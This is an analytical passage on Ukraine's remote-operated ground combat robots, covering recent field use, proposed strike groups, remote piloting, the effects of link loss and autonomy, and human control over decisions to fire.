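In 2025 a single robot with a heavy machine gun reportedly defended a crossroads for 45 days. The 3rd Army Corps, whose soldiers ran it, told Washington Technology that aerial drones watched the area and sent back pictures of any movement. Once somebody had confirmed a threat, an operator about 10 kilometres away received a signal and fired the gun. A stabilised mount steadied the robot's aim, but the corps does not describe the robot choosing a target or opening fire by itself.

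Over the 45 days, the robot drove out to the crossroads each day and withdrew to a covered place each evening, its company commander said in an interview recounted in Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. According to Kirichenko, it was also maintained and reloaded every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. None of these accounts identifies who did this work or how close to the front they had to go.

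The corps said the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough but did not say how many attacks there were. The company commander was speaking to the robot's manufacturer, which had an obvious interest in the story. A machine gun under drone observation could plausibly keep infantry away from a crossroads in daylight. But without knowing the number and size of the attacks, nobody outside the unit can judge whether the robot could replace an infantry team elsewhere.

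Unlike the fixed guns at Gaza, this robot could leave for repairs. But its operator needed links to both the robot and the drones, because without the drones the operator would have seen only the view from the robot's low camera.

### The landing at Kinburn Spit

On 13 July 2026 Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade announced that an unmanned boat had landed an armed ground robot on Kinburn Spit, a narrow peninsula on the Black Sea. *'A new era of war begins'* (York, 2026) describes the brigade's video, in which the robot rolls off the boat and later fires at a target. The brigade called the operation the first known combat mission of its kind.

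A colonel and a major directed and organised the operation, so people chose the beach and the task, but it is uncertain who chose the target. The robot's AI software helps find targets and can attack them in a semi-automatic or automatic mode, according to VietNamNet's *Ukraine công bố video về cuộc đổ bộ 'toàn robot' đầu tiên*. The brigade did not say which mode the robot used, and a video of a gun firing can't show whether a person pressed the trigger.

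According to the Ukrainian news site ZAXID.NET in *Українські військові провели перше у світі десантування робота на окупований берег*, the brigade did not say when the landing took place or what it achieved. Reports disagree about the robot's model, and VietNamNet could not tell whether anyone recovered it. Nearly three weeks before the announcement, Ukraine's southern command had said that Russian forces were withdrawing from positions in the area, so the robot may have met little resistance. The landing shows that one unmanned machine can deliver another to a hostile shore, but it is not yet evidence that such a raid can win a fight.

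### What a robotic strike group would need

Russian drones destroy most of the ground robots that Ukraine loses, so a robot that travels alone is vulnerable. In the Modern War Institute article, Rivero proposes that the US military send ground robots out together in a "robotic strike group". One might carry supplies or a casualty. Another would jam enemy drones and launch small drones of its own as a screen, and a third would shoot down any drones that got through. Aerial drones would help the ground robots navigate and find targets. Commanders could change the mix to suit the mission.

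The group is only a proposal, but Ukraine has used simpler strike forces. In July 2026, its 33rd Separate Assault Regiment attacked two houses where five Russian soldiers were hiding, according to Gwara Media (2026), which relied on the regiment's own account and video. According to Noone, the attack used three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns. The regiment said the attack killed all five soldiers and involved no Ukrainian infantry.

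Russian channels have described a much larger attack near Lyman in late October 2026. They say Russian drones beat back 28 ground robots, 20 carrying grenade launchers and eight carrying explosives. Pro-Russian sources claim that all 28 were destroyed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) found no confirmation from the Ukrainian command by 6 November, so the attack's size and outcome remain in doubt.

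If each robot has its own operator, a group like the one near Dobropillya that Noone describes needs five operators, and an attack by 28 robots needs 28, in addition to the drone crews. The operators must also coordinate their robots' movements. If the robot with the jammer gets stuck in a crater, somebody has to decide within seconds whether the supply robot behind it should wait in the open or go on without protection. The jammer's operator must also avoid cutting the group's own links. Ukrainian crews already lose radio contact because of their own side's jamming.

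If each link has a 95% chance of lasting through the attack and links fail independently, all five links in a small group would hold in 77% of attacks, but all 28 in a large one would hold in only 24%. If every robot carries explosives to the same trench, the attack can still succeed without one or two of them. But in Rivero's group each robot has a different job, so losing one link could leave the others without air defence. Jamming also tends to hit many links at once, much as the attack on the Gaza masts did, so spare robots may not help.

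The commanders in DARPA's swarm trials avoided most of this work by giving orders to groups of robots that planned their own routes. Ukraine's robots can seldom plan their own routes on broken ground. An officer of the Khartiia Corps told Deccan Herald that the robots' success in attacks always depends on how well the commander, staff and operators are trained.

### Flying a drone from 1,100 kilometres away

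Russian forces treat drone pilots as priority targets and attack their positions with artillery, bombs and drones. A Ukrainian unit called Orion has therefore moved some of its pilots far from the front. In *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet*, the unit says a pilot in western Ukraine used a laptop, a controller and an internet connection to fly a heavy drone by satellite link and deliver supplies to soldiers more than 1,100 kilometres away.

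Distance alone adds little delay. A radio signal covers 1,100 kilometres in less than four milliseconds, although the route through satellites and ground stations is longer. As in the remote driving trials, the quality of the connection and the equipment at each end probably matter more.

Orion's example involves an aerial drone, which can fly over obstacles its pilot fails to see. The operator of a ground robot needs a better picture to avoid mines and spot shell craters in the dark. Starlink terminals in Ukraine sometimes carry only about 10 megabits per second, which Rivero says produces poor video. The small farm robots needed less bandwidth than that, but following a row of maize is an easier task.

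Moving the pilot to the rear leaves many other people within reach of Russian drones. A van crew has to bring the ground robot forward, somebody has to load and launch it, and soldiers at the front have to come out to unload it. The van driver in CEPA's report hides under trees when drones pass and carries a shotgun in case one attacks. Rivero describes workshops within Ukrainian battalions, each with 10 to 12 people, that repair robots within hours and adapt them to new kinds of jamming.

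The Ukrainian foundation Come Back Alive, in Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Unmanned Ground Vehicles for Ukraine's Defense* (2026), maintains that ground robots change the jobs the army needs people to do but do not reduce the number of people it needs. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that each mission takes a large team, though the team can work kilometres from the fighting. Orion hopes to build control centres in western and central Ukraine where pilots could operate robots on any part of the front. These centres could reassign pilots from quiet sectors to busy ones, but every sector would still need its own ground crews.

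### When standing still is fatal

A haul truck or tractor that loses its link usually stops, which is safe because nobody is trying to destroy it. A robot that stops on an exposed road in Ukraine is an easy target for drones. A broken video link can strand a robot in a crater even if its motors and tracks still work.

The commander who took two and a half hours to move a casualty 1.7 kilometres thought that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail. If enemy fire caused all the failures and the risk were constant, the robot would face about a 2% chance of loss in every minute:

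0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 15 km/h, the same robot would have covered the distance in less than seven minutes. At the same risk per minute, it would have got through about 87% of the time. This calculation is rough, because the estimate of 95 failures was an offhand remark and a moving robot may be easier to spot than a stationary one. But it shows how signal losses of a few seconds each can add up to a delay that gets a casualty killed, even if each one is harmless on its own.

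Recovering a stranded robot also takes a new mission. The crew near Kharkiv needed several attempts to drag back a loaded robot weighing nearly 270 kilograms, using a second robot with a hook welded to it, known as "Mr. Hook". The commander of the company that ran the crossroads robot considers it unacceptable to risk a person's life to recover a piece of metal. If no recovery robot is available, the army loses the machine.

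Ukraine loses many ground robots. In late 2025 the head of the manufacturer Tencore said that one brigade was losing two to five a day. Washington Technology gives a price range of $10,000 to $30,000 per robot, so replacing that brigade's losses would cost between $0.6 million and $4.5 million a month. Armour would save some robots, but it adds weight, heat and cost. Ukraine has mostly chosen to build light robots and replace them quickly.

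### Robots that keep going without a link

When the link breaks, a robot could wait for the signal to return, drive back the way it came or carry on to its destination. Waiting suits cases where trees block the signal briefly. To drive back or carry on, the robot must find its own way, usually without GPS, because the jamming that broke the link may also have disrupted satellite navigation. Bidochko's list of current priorities includes navigating without GPS, recognising hazards, and continuing or returning after a loss of contact.

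In November 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Lava regiment reported that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without operator intervention. They had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model, and the robot used cameras and sensors to follow the route and detect obstacles. According to UA.News, the software let the operators focus less on driving and more on mines and drone ambushes.

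One successful trip is little evidence of how often such a robot would get lost. Somebody also had to scan the route beforehand, and new craters or heavy rain can soon make the model wrong. Robots that use the same supply route every night could help update the model on each trip, but there may be no chance to scan the route to a new attack. Hardie said in February 2026 that autonomous navigation on the ground was not yet reliable, and the head of the Ukrainian company Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

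Autonomous driving would also reduce the work per mission. If the robot on an 80-minute route needed help for a total of only ten minutes, one driver could handle eight robots instead of one, according to the fan-out formula. Jamming would lower that figure by disrupting several robots at once, and somebody would still have to watch for drones.

### Does distance make it easier to use force?

Critics of remote weapons argue that commanders use force more readily when none of their own soldiers can die. The attack near Lyptsi gives this some support. The senior officers went ahead although they half expected the Russians to destroy the drones early in the mission. They would have been much less likely to send infantry at the same risk.

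The case for robots is that soldiers sent in their place are often killed. CEPA's report describes an attempt to rescue one casualty with an armoured vehicle. A drone killed the driver, and further attempts to reach the casualty injured six more soldiers. Bidochko describes another rescue in which the army lost six robots before the seventh brought back a man who had been trapped for 33 days. At the prices above, the six lost robots cost between $60,000 and $180,000.

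The total number of lives the robots save is uncertain. According to the Modern War Institute article, the General Staff has reported a reduction in casualties of up to 30%, but Bidochko traces the figure to a 2024 model estimate of what systematic use of ground robots could achieve in the units they support. President Zelensky has equated 22,000 robot missions with lives saved more than 22,000 times, but most supply runs on foot would not have ended in a death.

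The argument that distance makes people quicker to shoot hardly applies to the great majority of missions, such as bringing water to a trench. It applies to the small share of robots that carry weapons, where the danger depends largely on who is near the target. Against a trench full of soldiers, a lower threshold for shooting means more attacks on people whom the army may lawfully fight. In a village, it could mean firing into a house that no commander would have risked infantry to approach, without soldiers at the door who might have noticed a family inside.

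### Who decides to fire

Ukraine's stated position is that people make the decision to fire. Officials told Washington Technology that a soldier must control and coordinate everything that happens in war. The analyst Olena Kryzhanivska says that children and elderly people still live in areas where the army fights, and that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill. Come Back Alive also says that people currently control lethal decisions. These are statements about policy and practice by people close to the army, not the text of a law. The targeting software reported at Kinburn shows that the equipment is capable of more autonomy than the policy allows.

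This position is harder to maintain when the link is lost. An unarmed robot that loses contact can drive home without harming anyone, but an armed one can no longer receive permission to fire. The enemy can therefore stop it from shooting by jamming the link, unless it is allowed to fire without permission, in which case a program makes the decision. An essay from West Point, summarised by DroneXL (2026), warns of an accountability gap when machines make life-and-death choices, because it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrongful death.

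With some drones, a person already selects the target on a screen and software guides the drone over the final 500 metres, where jamming is often worst. The operator still decides whether to attack, but does so earlier and may be unable to reverse the decision. A ground robot travelling at 15 km/h would take two minutes to cover that distance.

In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade sent robots carrying explosives against a Russian position. By the brigade's account, one was already approaching a wrecked dugout when the soldiers inside surrendered, and aerial drones then led the survivors to Ukrainian lines. They lived because someone was still watching and could stop the robot. If the robot had been finishing its approach without a link, its own software would have had to recognise the surrender.
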